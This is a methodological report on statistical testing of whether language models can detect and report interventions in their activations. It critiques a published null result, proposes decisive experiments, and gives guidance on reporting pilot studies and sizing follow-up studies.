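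Showing that a model cannot introspect at any setting takes more trials than showing it at one. The researcher has to pass the equivalence test at every combination of layer and strength, and failing one test by chance is enough to defeat the claim. To have an 80% chance of passing all the tests across 40 independent settings, the researcher needs about 742 trials of each kind per setting instead of 326.

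### Ferrara's test of eight models

In August 2026, Emilio Ferrara published an equivalence test of this kind in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*. He took over 78,000 measurements on eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, and concludes that current open-weight models can't introspect on the changes he made to their activations.

Each trial starts with a question from an ordinary benchmark, such as a school maths problem. Software alters the model's activations as it reads, for example by scaling them or setting them to zero, and the model has to say whether its computation changed. Sham trials use the same question but leave the activations unchanged. In a further control, Ferrara disturbed the same place in the network with a random direction. In another, a second copy of the model used only the visible text to judge whether the computation had changed.

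He summarises the results with the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen intervention trial gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen sham trial, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For yes-or-no answers it reduces to

AUROC = 0.5 + (hit rate − false-positive rate) / 2

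A hit rate of 20% with no false positives, like Lindsey's result for Opus 4.1, gives a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Ferrara found a score of about 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of intervention and sham trials, which amounts to 16 more "yes" answers in the intervention trials than in the sham trials.

Ferrara reported the smallest margin that would pass the test, rather than fixing one in advance. It was 0.11 percentage points of AUROC at the 5% level and 0.15 points at p < 0.0001. Reporting the margin this way prevents a researcher from choosing a convenient one after seeing the data, but readers must judge whether it is small enough. Here it clearly is, since 0.15 points of AUROC means the hit rate exceeds the false-positive rate by less than 0.3 points. The result falls in the third row of the table above because his 95% interval for d′, 0.0017 to 0.0062, excludes zero.

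### The positive control and the probe

A null result is informative only if the method would have detected the ability in a model that has it. Researchers check this with a positive control, a case where they know the effect exists. Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to report interventions, using 400 random directions, and tested it on 100 others. The trained model reported all 100 interventions and made no false claims in 100 sham trials, for a d′ of 5.15.

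This positive control rules out a broken pipeline and shows that the method detects an overwhelming signal, but a weaker ability could still go unnoticed in a small sample. A second control with a partly trained model that reports perhaps 10% of interventions would test this. Another weakness is that the positive control used a different intervention. It replaced the activations at the first three tokens with a random direction, while the main experiment scaled the model's own activations.

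Ferrara also checked whether the intervention left anything to report. At the layer where he intervened, a linear probe distinguished intervention from sham trials with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral 7B. With 48 test cases, the Mistral figure has an interval of 61% to 85%. At the deeper layers he tested, the probes made no errors. He attributes the failure to the path from the internal state to the verbal report.

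Rubin and colleagues' results complicate that explanation. The table shows how often a probe on OLMo 3 32B and the model itself located the altered sentence. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

| Model and injection layer | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining, layer 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model, layer 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |
| Released base model, layer 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |

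In the released model, moving the injection from layer 6 to layer 0 shrank the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's own from 45 points to less than 10. A large gap at one layer therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a path from its activations to its reports. It is also easy for a probe to succeed. When Rubin and colleagues injected strong random vectors into networks with random weights, a probe still found the altered sentence 21.5% of the time after 256 further tokens, compared with 10.9% without an injection.

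### The number of independent units

The 78,000 measurements come from far fewer questions and models. The "dose" experiment varied the strength of the intervention, and the "breadth" experiment varied its type and layer.

| Part of Ferrara's study | Models | Questions per model | Complete pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose experiment | 2 | 384 (32 from each of 12 benchmarks) | 11,216 |
| Eight-model comparison | 8 | 24 (2 from each of 12 benchmarks) | 508 |
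| Breadth experiment | 3 | 16 (4 from each of 4 benchmarks) | 1,113 |

The bound of 0.15 points comes entirely from the dose experiment, which covers Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, with one kind of question and an intervention at layer 16. Ferrara computed the bound by resampling questions rather than single trials, so reusing questions should not make the interval too narrow. But resampling questions cannot extend the bound from two models to eight.

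The comparison of all eight models is far less precise. GLM-4-9B reported a change on 6 of 90 intervention trials and 4 of 88 sham trials. Even if the trials were independent, the 90% interval for the difference would run from −4 to 8 percentage points, which doesn't establish equivalence within 5 points. The trials are not independent, because they come from 24 questions. A second seed merely repeats the first trial when the temperature is 0 and the intervention has no random step. Two models contributed only 10 and 12 complete pairs, because most of their answers did not fit the required format.

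*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* includes rules for what a researcher can claim from each outcome. Under these rules, a null result with valid checks supports a claim about the limits of what the model reports under the tested conditions, but not a claim that the model lacks all introspective access. The abstract's phrase "inability of current open-weight models to introspect" is broader than the claim these rules support.

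### Constant answers and missing answers

The bound is tight mainly because the two models almost never changed their answers. Qwen2.5-7B, which accounted for two thirds of the pairs, nearly always reported no change, and Mistral 7B nearly always reported one. The width of the published interval implies that the two answers in a pair differed in only about 20 to 30 of the 11,216 pairs.

When a model gives the same answer on every trial, the bootstrap interval has zero width. In the eight-model comparison, Qwen2.5-7B denied a change on all 94 intervention trials that gave a usable answer. Ferrara notes that such an interval reflects a lack of variation and does not mean the rate was precisely measured as zero. The exact upper limit on Qwen's hit rate is 3.8% if the 94 trials are independent, and 14% if the 24 questions are the independent units.

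A constant "no" also hides how well a model could separate the trials. A model with a d′ of 1.8, the value for the altered Gemma 3 27B, might say "yes" on only one injection trial in a thousand. Its false-positive rate would then be practically zero and its AUROC 0.5005, well within Ferrara's bound. Graded scores from the same model, such as its probability of "yes", would give an AUROC of about 0.90. An equivalence test on yes-or-no answers therefore limits how well the model's answers separate the trials, but doesn't rule out that the model can tell them apart.

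Ferrara found a graded signal of this kind in Qwen2.5-7B. The model attached a confidence rating to each denial, and the ratings averaged 0.62 on intervention trials and 0.86 on sham trials. The ratings separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647, while the answers themselves gave exactly 0.5. Ferrara considers this result established, but it is the largest of eight estimates. Its interval of 0.57 to 0.72 was also calculated as if repeated trials of one question were independent. If the repeats added no information, the interval would widen to about 0.50 to 0.80. The lower confidence on intervention trials could also be a side effect of disrupted processing.

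Answers that don't fit the required format cause another problem. Interventions produced more of them than sham trials did, and Ferrara excluded a pair if either answer was unusable. When he counted unusable answers as "no change" instead, the pooled d′ moved from 0.004 to −0.122, an AUROC of roughly 0.48, which is far outside the margin of 0.15 points. He correctly points out that neither method gives evidence of detection, but the result is equivalent to guessing within 0.15 points only when the pairs with unusable answers are excluded.

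### Whether the interventions are comparable

Studies that found models could detect interventions mostly added a vector representing a concept. Ferrara's interventions scaled or removed what was already in the activations, which may be harder to notice. In *Latent Introspection*, concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 21.1 percentage points, while equally strong random noise raised it by 0.24. A model can therefore report injected concepts but fail to report disturbances that don't represent a concept.

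Intervention strengths are hard to compare because the studies measure them differently. Ferrara measured how much an intervention changed the model's next-token probabilities, and the effect was four times as large in Qwen as in Mistral. Other studies measure the length of the added vector. For comparison, setting an activation to zero changes it by exactly its own length. Rubin and colleagues estimate that the vector that gave Llama 3.1 8B its 88% localisation accuracy was about twice as long as a typical activation. Their own strongest vectors were four times as long in the localisation test and eight times as long in the experiment on networks with random weights.

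Ferrara's control with random directions suggests that the kind of disturbance affects how often a model reports a change. GLM-4-9B reported one on 38.0% of trials with a random direction, compared with 6.7% under the intended intervention and 4.5% of sham trials. The AUROC for random-direction trials against sham trials is about 0.67. Ferrara interprets this pattern, which appeared in most of the models, as a response to disturbance in general. The pattern is a good reason to deny that the models recognise what was altered, but a weaker reason to deny that they detect an alteration. A bias towards "yes" could also explain the increase, however.

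Other models do report perturbations that carry no content, if the perturbations are strong enough. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, gave each model one sentence and asked whether a perturbation had been applied. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero, and Gaussian noise adds random numbers to them. Without a perturbation, no model said "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strength, most models said "yes" at least 66.0% of the time with dropout and 95.9% with noise. For noise, this corresponds to an AUROC of at least 0.92.

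These figures conflict with a general claim that open models can't detect changes to their activations, but not with Ferrara's bound for two models and one kind of intervention. The rise in "yes" answers could also partly reflect the usual bias towards "yes".

### Models that answer "no"

A null result may depend on the prompt as much as on the model. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B is the clearest case. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues described the injection correctly to the model but gave it no further information, its probability of answering "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. A study with enough trials would have found these equivalent, even within Ferrara's margin. When the researchers gave it the document explaining how a model could introspect, the same injections raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

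*Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (vgel.me), an earlier experiment on this model, shows that the effect can be hard to detect in sampled answers. Injecting "cat" raised the probability of "yes" from 0.150% to 0.522%. Detecting this difference by sampling would take about 3,800 trials with the injection and as many without it, and at temperature 0 the answer would always be "no". After the model read an explanation of introspection, the same vector raised the probability from 0.757% to 53.1%.

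A general shift towards "yes" accounts for only part of the second result. The shift was about 5.0 logits on the question about injection and about 1.6 logits on control questions with the same explanation. The small shift without the explanation has no matched control, so it is weak evidence by itself.

Both studies also applied the model's final output step to earlier layers. In the main study, the probability of "yes" under injection approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe this as a detection signal that the final layers weaken. According to vgel.me, however, the method can mislead. The late layers were also somewhat biased towards "yes" even without an injection.

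Post-training may teach a model to answer "no". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* raised Gemma's hit rate from 10.8% to 63.8% by weakening one effect of post-training, so the original rate understated what Gemma could report.

Ferrara told models to act as a careful introspection assistant and return only a structured data object, which may have made them more likely to answer "no". A rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma 3 27B but not in Qwen3-235B, so its effect on Ferrara's smaller models is hard to predict. An equivalence test on one prompt can't rule out that the models would show the ability with a different prompt.

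### Small models that pass localisation tests

Results conflict most sharply for Llama 3.1 8B. In Ferrara's study, its answers were no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.482 over 56 pairs, but it reached 88% in Hahami and colleagues' localisation test.

The layer could explain much of the difference. The 88% came from injection at layer 2, while Ferrara's comparison of eight models used layer 16, within the range where the model localised no better than chance. His breadth experiment covered layers 8 to 31, so it also left out the earliest layers, where both Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 32B localised best. In that experiment, he asked models which layer the change had occurred in, rather than which sentence, and they declined to name a layer on 967 of 1,184 intervention trials.

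The question asked could also affect the result. Fornasiere and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3.1 32B were among the three models that did less well when asked whether a perturbation had been applied. Yet Llama 3.1 8B localises perturbations well, as does OLMo 3 32B, which is closely related to OLMo 3.1 32B. This suggests that some models can locate a perturbation when the question assumes there is one, but can't reliably detect whether there is one. Success on a localisation test therefore doesn't refute a null result on yes-or-no detection.

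### An experiment to decide between the explanations

The existing studies differ in layer, intervention, question and prompt at the same time, so comparing their results can't show which difference matters. One team could vary these separately in the same models. The experiment should include Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 27B. Gemma reports injections without special training, so it would be a more realistic positive control than a fine-tuned model.

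1. Reproduce the 88% localisation result in Llama 3.1 8B and the detection result in Gemma, with the same code that will run the other tests.
2. Use three interventions: concept vectors, random vectors and scaling. Match them by their effect on the model's next-token probabilities.
3. Apply each at three depths: near the first layer, in the middle, and about two thirds of the way up.
4. After each intervention, ask for a written yes-or-no answer in Ferrara's format, read the probability of "yes" after a plain question, and run the ten-sentence localisation test.
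5. Ask matched factual questions under the same interventions to measure the bias towards "yes".
6. Repeat the yes-or-no questions with a document that explains how a model could introspect.

With 326 concepts or questions for each combination, steps 2 to 4 take 8,802 intervention trials per model. Showing that localisation accuracy is within 5 percentage points of the 10% expected from guessing takes 309 trials, so 326 per combination is enough for that test too.

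| Result in the small models | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| All three measures succeed near the first layer and fail in the middle | Ferrara intervened at unsuitable layers |
| Concept vectors succeed, but scaling fails at every layer | The null result applies to his kind of intervention |
| The probability of "yes" rises more than on the factual questions, but the written answer stays "no" | The model separates the trials but doesn't report it |
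| Localisation succeeds, but the probability of "yes" rises no more than on the factual questions | The model can locate a disturbance without detecting whether there is one |
| All measures are equivalent to guessing, while Gemma succeeds | The small models lack the ability under these conditions |

The last result would be far stronger evidence that a model cannot introspect than any existing study provides, but it would apply only to the models, interventions and prompts tested.

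## Reporting a small pilot and sizing the study that follows

Few researchers can start with hundreds of concepts and several models, so many begin with a pilot, a small study of perhaps ten concepts and one model, to learn whether and how to run a larger one. A pilot is worth reporting if the wording matches the evidence. It can also help in planning the next study, but its hit rate is a poor guide to how large that study should be. As before, numbers without a named source are this report's calculations.

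### From the raw table to the abstract

Imagine a researcher who injects ten concepts into an open model with 8 billion parameters. She samples three answers per concept, using three sampling seeds, and runs ten control trials. Beforehand, she tried eight combinations of layer and strength on five other words and fixed the best one. She labels all 40 answers herself, so no grading model is involved. The invented results are:

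| Trials | Claims to detect an injection |
|---|---|
| "Thunder" | 3 of 3 |
| "Lantern" | 3 of 3 |
| "Debt" | 3 of 3 |
| "Bridge", "carpet", "hunger", "island", "justice", "needle", "winter" | 0 of 3 for each |
| Controls | 0 of 10 |

Nine hits in 30 trials give a rate of 30%, with a Wilson interval of 17% to 48% if the trials are independent. They clearly aren't, because the three answers for each concept always agreed. The estimated intraclass correlation is 1.1, above its maximum of 1, which shows how rough such an estimate is with ten concepts. If the correlation is 1, the 30 trials carry only as much information as ten independent ones, and three concepts in ten give an interval of 11% to 60%. If it is 0.35, the lower estimate for Gemma 3 27B, the interval is 14% to 53%. Ten concepts are too few to show which value is right, so the widest interval is the safest to report.

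The controls are the weakest part of the pilot. None of the ten clean trials produced a false positive, but with so few trials the false-positive rate could still be as high as 31%, slightly more than the observed hit rate. Fisher's exact test comparing hits on three of ten concepts with no false positives in ten clean trials gives p = 0.21. Even if all 30 injection trials were independent, the p-value would be 0.08.

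More controls would fix this with little extra work. With three of the ten concepts detected and 30 clean controls, p falls to 0.012, and with 100 clean controls it falls to 0.0006. More sampling seeds for the same ten words would barely help.

The researcher could write either of these abstracts from the same data:

| | Overstated | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Small language models can introspect | Reports of injected concepts in an 8B language model: a pilot study |
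| Hits | An 8B model detected injected concepts in 30% of trials (95% CI 17% to 48%). | An 8B model claimed to detect an injection for three of ten concepts (95% Wilson interval 11% to 60%), each time in all three sampled answers. |
| Controls | It never made a false claim. | It made no false claims in ten control trials, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 31%. |
| Scope | The result was robust across three random seeds. | All results come from one model and one prompt, at a layer and strength chosen from eight combinations on five other words. |
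| Conclusion | Introspection emerges well below the scale of frontier models. | The pilot can't show whether injection makes such claims more likely, or whether it also makes the model say "yes" to unrelated questions. A study with 60 new concepts, 100 controls and matched questions will test both. |

The overstated abstract contains no arithmetic errors, but its interval counts each concept three times, "never" is based on ten trials, and the "three random seeds" are three sampled answers from one network. Its conclusion about scale comes from a study of one model size.

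### What each result permits

The accurate abstract uses "claimed to detect" because the pilot had no matched factual questions and so can't rule out a general bias towards "yes". Better controls would allow stronger wording, even with the same number of concepts.

| Result | Wording it supports | Wording it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 concepts, 0 of 10 controls | "The model claimed a detection for three of ten concepts." | "Injection makes the model claim a detection." |
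| 3 of 10 concepts, 0 of 100 controls | "Injection makes this model more likely to claim a detection." | "The model notices the injection." |
| The same, with no rise in "yes" answers or scores on matched questions | "This model detects some injected concepts." | "It detects 30% of concepts." |
| 0 of 10 concepts | "The model reported none of ten; its rate for similar concepts could be as high as 31%." | "The model can't introspect." |
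| 3 of 10 concepts in one model, 6 of 10 in another (p = 0.37) | Both rates, each with its interval | "The second model is better at introspection." |

### The reporting list

A reader can check these distinctions only if the paper contains the necessary details. Ten items are enough for a small study:

| Item | Entry for the example pilot |
|---|---|
| Claim | One 8B model claims a detection for some injected concepts |
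| Unit of analysis | The concept, not the trial |
| Counts at every level | 1 model, 1 prompt, 10 concepts, 3 sampled answers per concept, 10 control trials |
| Raw counts per concept | 3 of 3 for "thunder", "lantern" and "debt"; 0 of 3 for each of the other seven |
| Type of interval | 95% Wilson interval for concepts, 95% exact interval for controls |
| Settings tried | 8 combinations of layer and strength, on 5 other words; no other prompts |
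| Exclusions | None |
| Grader checks | The researcher labelled every answer without seeing which trials were controls |
| Stopping rule | 10 concepts and 10 controls, fixed beforehand |
| Released transcripts | All 40 answers, and the 40 from the search |

Papers often leave out the stopping rule, although it can change what a rate means. Suppose the true detection rate is 10%, and a researcher tests one new concept after another until the third hit. Three divided by the number of concepts tested will then average 14%. A reader who knows the rule can correct the bias by subtracting one from both the number of hits and the number of concepts. A third hit on the tenth concept then gives 2/9, or 22%, instead of 30%.

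Full transcripts matter because a few striking answers can make a success that occurs 20% of the time look typical. Lindsey handles this well by labeling his first examples as cherry-picked and specifying that he selected the contrasting prompts and injection strengths, but not the sampled answers. He also warns that the model may make up details beyond detecting and naming the concept, such as a claim that the thought feels intrusive.

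For larger evaluations, Miller recommends reporting the number of questions and the number of clusters next to each score, with the standard error in parentheses below the score. The same format works for concepts and trials, though a pilot should report the interval instead of the standard error.

A results file with one row per trial makes reanalysis easy. Chandrahas uses columns for the item, model and score, plus optional ones for the category and repeat number. An injection study would add the prompt, layer, strength and vector method. When he reanalysed a published ranking, only each model's overall accuracy was public, so he could not compare the models question by question. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant, and he notes that a question-by-question analysis could only have reduced that number.

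### Medicine's rules for pilots

Medicine has detailed rules for reporting pilots. CONSORT is its standard checklist for reports of randomised trials, and *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016) extends it to pilot trials. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* updated the main checklist, which now has 30 items and a new section on open science. The European clinical research network ECRIN still lists the pilot extension alongside it in a guide also titled *CONSORT 2025 statement*. The extension does not directly cover non-randomised studies, but Eldridge and colleagues expect many of its principles to apply to them.

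Much of their advice applies unchanged to introspection pilots. The title should contain the word "pilot" or "feasibility". The report should explain the study's size, any changes to its methods and why it ended. It should also give the numerator and denominator for every percentage, so readers can compute a confidence interval if the paper has none. In one of their examples, a procedure succeeded in 30 of 30 patients, which gives a Wilson interval of 89% to 100%.

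They also recommend setting criteria, before the pilot starts, for whether to go ahead with the main study. In a concept injection pilot, these could cover the share of coherent answers, the grader's agreement with a person, and the number of false positives. Eldridge and colleagues caution against strict cut-offs, since a pilot can miss one by chance. If 92% of a model's answers are coherent in the long run, a pilot with 30 answers will still miss a 90% cut-off about one time in five. As an alternative, they describe a traffic-light system with a middle range in which researchers change the method before going ahead.

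The advice on significance tests applies only partly to introspection pilots. Eldridge and colleagues recommend against testing whether a treatment works, because a pilot is usually too small, and suggest reporting confidence intervals without p-values. That advice suits a pilot that compares two models or estimates a rate. But a claim that the ability exists can rest on a very small sample if there are many controls. Detecting three of ten concepts with no false positives in 100 controls would be enough, for example. Eldridge and colleagues also allow a test if the study is large enough.

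Researchers often ignore this advice. *The statistical interpretation of pilot trials* cites a survey in which 21 of 26 pilot studies ran significance tests. It argues for loosening the threshold instead of banning the tests, and cites proposals for one-sided thresholds of 0.20 or 0.25. The example pilot, with a one-sided p-value of 0.105, would meet either threshold. That is a reasonable basis for running a larger study, but not for claiming that the model detects anything.

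Medicine and introspection research differ most in their reasons for keeping a pilot small. A medical pilot tests recruitment and consent, and it protects patients from an unnecessary large trial. An extra experimental trial on an open 8B model takes only seconds of compute. *Introducing the CONSORT extension to pilot trials* criticises studies that are called pilots only because they are small, with no clear intention of running a main trial. An introspection paper should likewise use the word only if a larger study is planned, and should explain why the researcher could not run that study straight away.

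### Why the pilot's effect shouldn't set the next sample size

Researchers often put the effect found in a pilot into a power calculation, which gives the sample size needed for a chosen chance of detecting that effect. Kraemer and colleagues warn against this in *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations* (2006). They expect the main results to be that researchers abandon studies worth doing and make the studies they do run too small.

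To illustrate both, suppose model A detects 20% of concepts and model B detects 10%, and a pilot tests each model on ten concepts, with one trial per concept.

| Pilot result | How often it happens | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| A does no better than B | 38% | Abandon the comparison |
| A is ahead by one concept (10 points) | 25% | Plan for the true difference |
| A is ahead by two or more (20 points or more) | 37% | Plan a study that is too small |

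If the pilot finds 30% for A and 10% for B, a standard calculation for 80% power gives a sample size of 62 concepts per model. At the true rates, a study of that size has a 34% chance of finding a significant difference.

Medical guidance has moved toward Kraemer's view. The *Pilot Studies* page from NCCIH, one of the US National Institutes of Health, lists estimating effect sizes for power calculations among the most common misuses of pilots. According to *The Role of Pilot Feasibility & Acceptability Studies in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Neilands, Stewart and Gregorich, 2022), pilots now focus less on effect sizes and more on whether the methods work.

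Boston University's *Design considerations for pilot studies in clinical and translational research* (2018) describes Kraemer's alternative, in which the researcher takes only the control group's results from the pilot and then chooses the smallest effect that would matter. In an introspection study, the researcher can use the pilot to estimate the false-positive rate, the share of garbled answers and the grader's errors, but chooses the smallest difference worth detecting based on the claim the study is meant to support.

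### Sizing a study of one model

The example pilot did not settle whether its model claims detections more often under injection. Suppose the researcher wants the next study to find an effect if the true detection rate is at least 10%. She runs one trial on each of 60 new concepts, plus 100 clean controls. If the model makes no false claims on the controls, she needs at least four hits for a p-value below 0.05. At a true detection rate of 10%, she has an 86% chance of getting them.

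The whole study takes 160 answers, plus the matched questions. It would establish that injection has an effect, but the rate would remain uncertain. Six hits in 60, for example, give an interval of 5% to 20%.

### Sizing a comparison of two models

Telling two rates apart requires far more concepts. For true rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, one trial per concept and different concepts for each model, the number per model for 80% power is

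n = ( 1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) )² / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 20% and 10%, this gives 199 concepts per model. The next table shows the results for other sample sizes if those are the true rates.

| Concepts per model | Power | Smallest significant difference | Average significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16% | 20 points | 25 points |
| 50 | 29% | 14 points | 18 points |
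| 100 | 51% | 10 points | 14 points |
| 199 | 80% | 7 points | 11 points |

With 50 concepts, an observed difference of 10 points can't be significant at these rates, even though the true difference is 10 points. Only samples that show a difference of at least 14 points pass the test, so significant results exaggerate the true difference by a factor of about 1.8 on average. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this factor the exaggeration ratio. They find that it is 1.12 at 80% power and becomes a problem below about 50% power.

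To compute the ratio, a researcher has to assume a true effect, which Gelman and Carlin insist must come from outside the study. Their main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 8 percentage points more often than the others (p = 0.015). Other research on sex ratios suggests that any real difference is well below 1 point. If the difference were 1 point, significant results from such a survey would exaggerate its size eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

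Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, admits that he would not typically use these calculations, because he does not want to summarise results by their significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, finds this surprising, since the original article recommends them quite forcefully. Gelman's reason matters here because the ratio describes only results that pass a significance test. If researchers report every difference with its interval, significant or not, the estimates are right on average even with 50 concepts, although each is imprecise.

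### Pairing by concept

Testing both models on the same concepts can reduce the number needed. Some of the difference between two separate samples comes from one model getting easier words, and pairing removes this part. Miller's formula for a paired comparison is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K ) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect and K is the number of answers per concept from each model. The two σ² terms are the variances from sampling answers. The ω² term is the variance across concepts of the difference between the two models' true rates, and it shrinks if the same concepts are easy for both models. The table shows the number of concepts needed to tell 20% from 10% at an intraclass correlation of 0.35. Each column assumes a different correlation between the two models' per-concept detection rates.

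| Answers per concept | No correlation | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 197 | 164 | 144 |
| 5 | 95 | 62 | 42 |
| 10 | 82 | 49 | 29 |

Pairing saves relatively little with one answer per concept, because the randomness of each answer obscures how easy the concept is. It saves much more when each concept has several answers, or when researchers read the probability of "yes" directly. Repeats reduce the number of concepts needed but not the total number of trials. At a correlation of 0.5, a study needs 164 trials per model with one answer per concept and 310 with five.

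The correlation probably depends on what the study compares. Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B shared none of their ten easiest words, so pairing may not help much for unrelated models. It should help more when the study compares two prompts in one model, or the same model before and after training. Pairing does no harm if the correlation is zero.

The analysis also has to pair the two models' results by concept. Suppose model A detects 11 of 50 concepts and model B detects 4, which is just significant in an unpaired test. If A detects all four of B's concepts and seven more, McNemar's test, which counts only the concepts on which the models disagree, gives p = 0.016. If the two sets of detected concepts don't overlap, it gives p = 0.12. The totals are the same in both cases, so a reader needs the results for each concept to know which p-value is right.

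### Using a standard deviation from ten concepts

If the outcome is a graded score, such as the rise in the probability of "yes", the sample size depends on how much the score varies between concepts. A standard deviation from ten concepts may be much too low, and the next study would then be too small. Whitehead, Julious and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial*, describe a correction by Browne, who replaces the variance with the upper end of its one-sided 80% confidence interval:

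corrected variance = s² × k / χ²

Here k is the number of concepts minus one, and χ² is the 20th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. With ten concepts, the variance is multiplied by 9/5.38 = 1.67, and the standard deviation by about 1.3. With 30 concepts, the standard deviation grows by only 14%.

Suppose a pilot finds that the probability of "yes" rises by 15 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points between concepts. A margin of ±5 points then requires 62 concepts without the correction and 103 with it.

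The correction often makes a study larger than it needs to be. *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters* found in simulations that this happens in 80% of cases, and that the excess can reach 50% after small pilots. The correction is easier to justify in an introspection study, where adding forty concepts usually takes little extra work, than in a clinical trial, where an oversized study means recruiting patients unnecessarily.

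*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* explains that the widely cited rule of 12 participants per group in a pilot concerns how precisely the pilot estimates the variance, not its chance of detecting an effect. Twelve concepts may therefore be enough to plan a study, but the rule doesn't justify drawing conclusions from them.

### Publishing now or waiting

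Publishing early has clear benefits when a small study supports an existence claim. Lindsey's main result rested on about ten successful answers, and several teams have since tested and criticised it in open models. Rivera and Africa published a one-model version of their study before the larger one. Speed also matters for commercial models, which may not stay available long enough for a larger study.

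The main argument for waiting is that a small study may fail to answer its question. *Targeting Next Generations to Change the Common Practice of Underpowered Research* rejects the view that some evidence is better than none when participants are scarce. It points out that better measurements can give a small study enough power, and that an urgent question does not make a weak study more informative.

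This argument is convincing for most pilots on open models. An 8B model would take a few minutes to produce the 160 answers in the study proposed above, so publishing the ten-concept version first saves almost no time. Publishing a small study makes more sense if each new unit, such as a pretrained network, is expensive, or if the model will soon become unavailable. Otherwise, the researcher can use the pilot to fix the method and report the pilot in an appendix to the larger study.

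Researchers should report a pilot somewhere even if it found nothing and nobody follows it up. According to *A tutorial on pilot studies*, many medical pilots never get published, often because of the way their results are presented. Leaving pilots out can badly distort the evidence. Suppose the true detection rate is 10%, and researchers publish a ten-concept pilot only if it finds at least three hits. About 7% of pilots would be published, with an average detection rate of 32%, and combining them would give a narrow interval around that inflated rate.

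### Pooling pilots

Researchers can pool several complete, comparable pilots to answer questions that no single pilot could. If six teams test the same model with the same prompt, layer and strength, and each team uses ten concepts that no other team uses, they can add their counts. Six results like the one in the example would make 18 concepts in 60, with an interval of 20% to 43%. The 60 clean controls would put an upper bound of 6% on the false-positive rate, and the difference between 18 in 60 and none in 60 would be highly significant. If all six teams used the same ten words, the data would cover only ten concepts. Teams can avoid this by dividing a public word list among themselves.

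If every pilot uses a different model, adding the counts answers the wrong question. Suppose six models detect 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 of ten concepts. The total is 12 in 60, and a Wilson interval on that total runs from 12% to 32%. That interval applies to these six models. For the average over models of this kind, the researcher treats each model as one observation:

1. Compute the detection rate of each model. Here the average is 20%, with a standard deviation of 18 points.
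2. Compute a t interval from the six rates, which gives 1% to 39%.
3. Estimate the part of the variance that comes from testing only ten concepts per model, using rate × (1 − rate) / 9 for each model and taking the average.
4. Subtract this from the variance of the six rates. The square root of the remainder, about 13 points, estimates how much the models really differ.

A researcher planning a multi-model study needs the last figure, which no single pilot could provide. An estimate from six models is still very rough. If the pilots also differ in prompts, vectors or graders, the estimate includes the effects of those differences, so teams that want to pool their results should agree on at least one prompt and one grading rule.

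Adding a pilot to the larger study that follows it can also bias the result. The pilot's concepts may count towards the final result only if the researcher did not use them to choose the settings and would have continued whatever the pilot found. Suppose the true rate is 10%, and she continues only after at least three hits in ten concepts. Adding 90 new concepts to those ten then gives a rate of 12.2% on average, compared with 10% for the new concepts alone.
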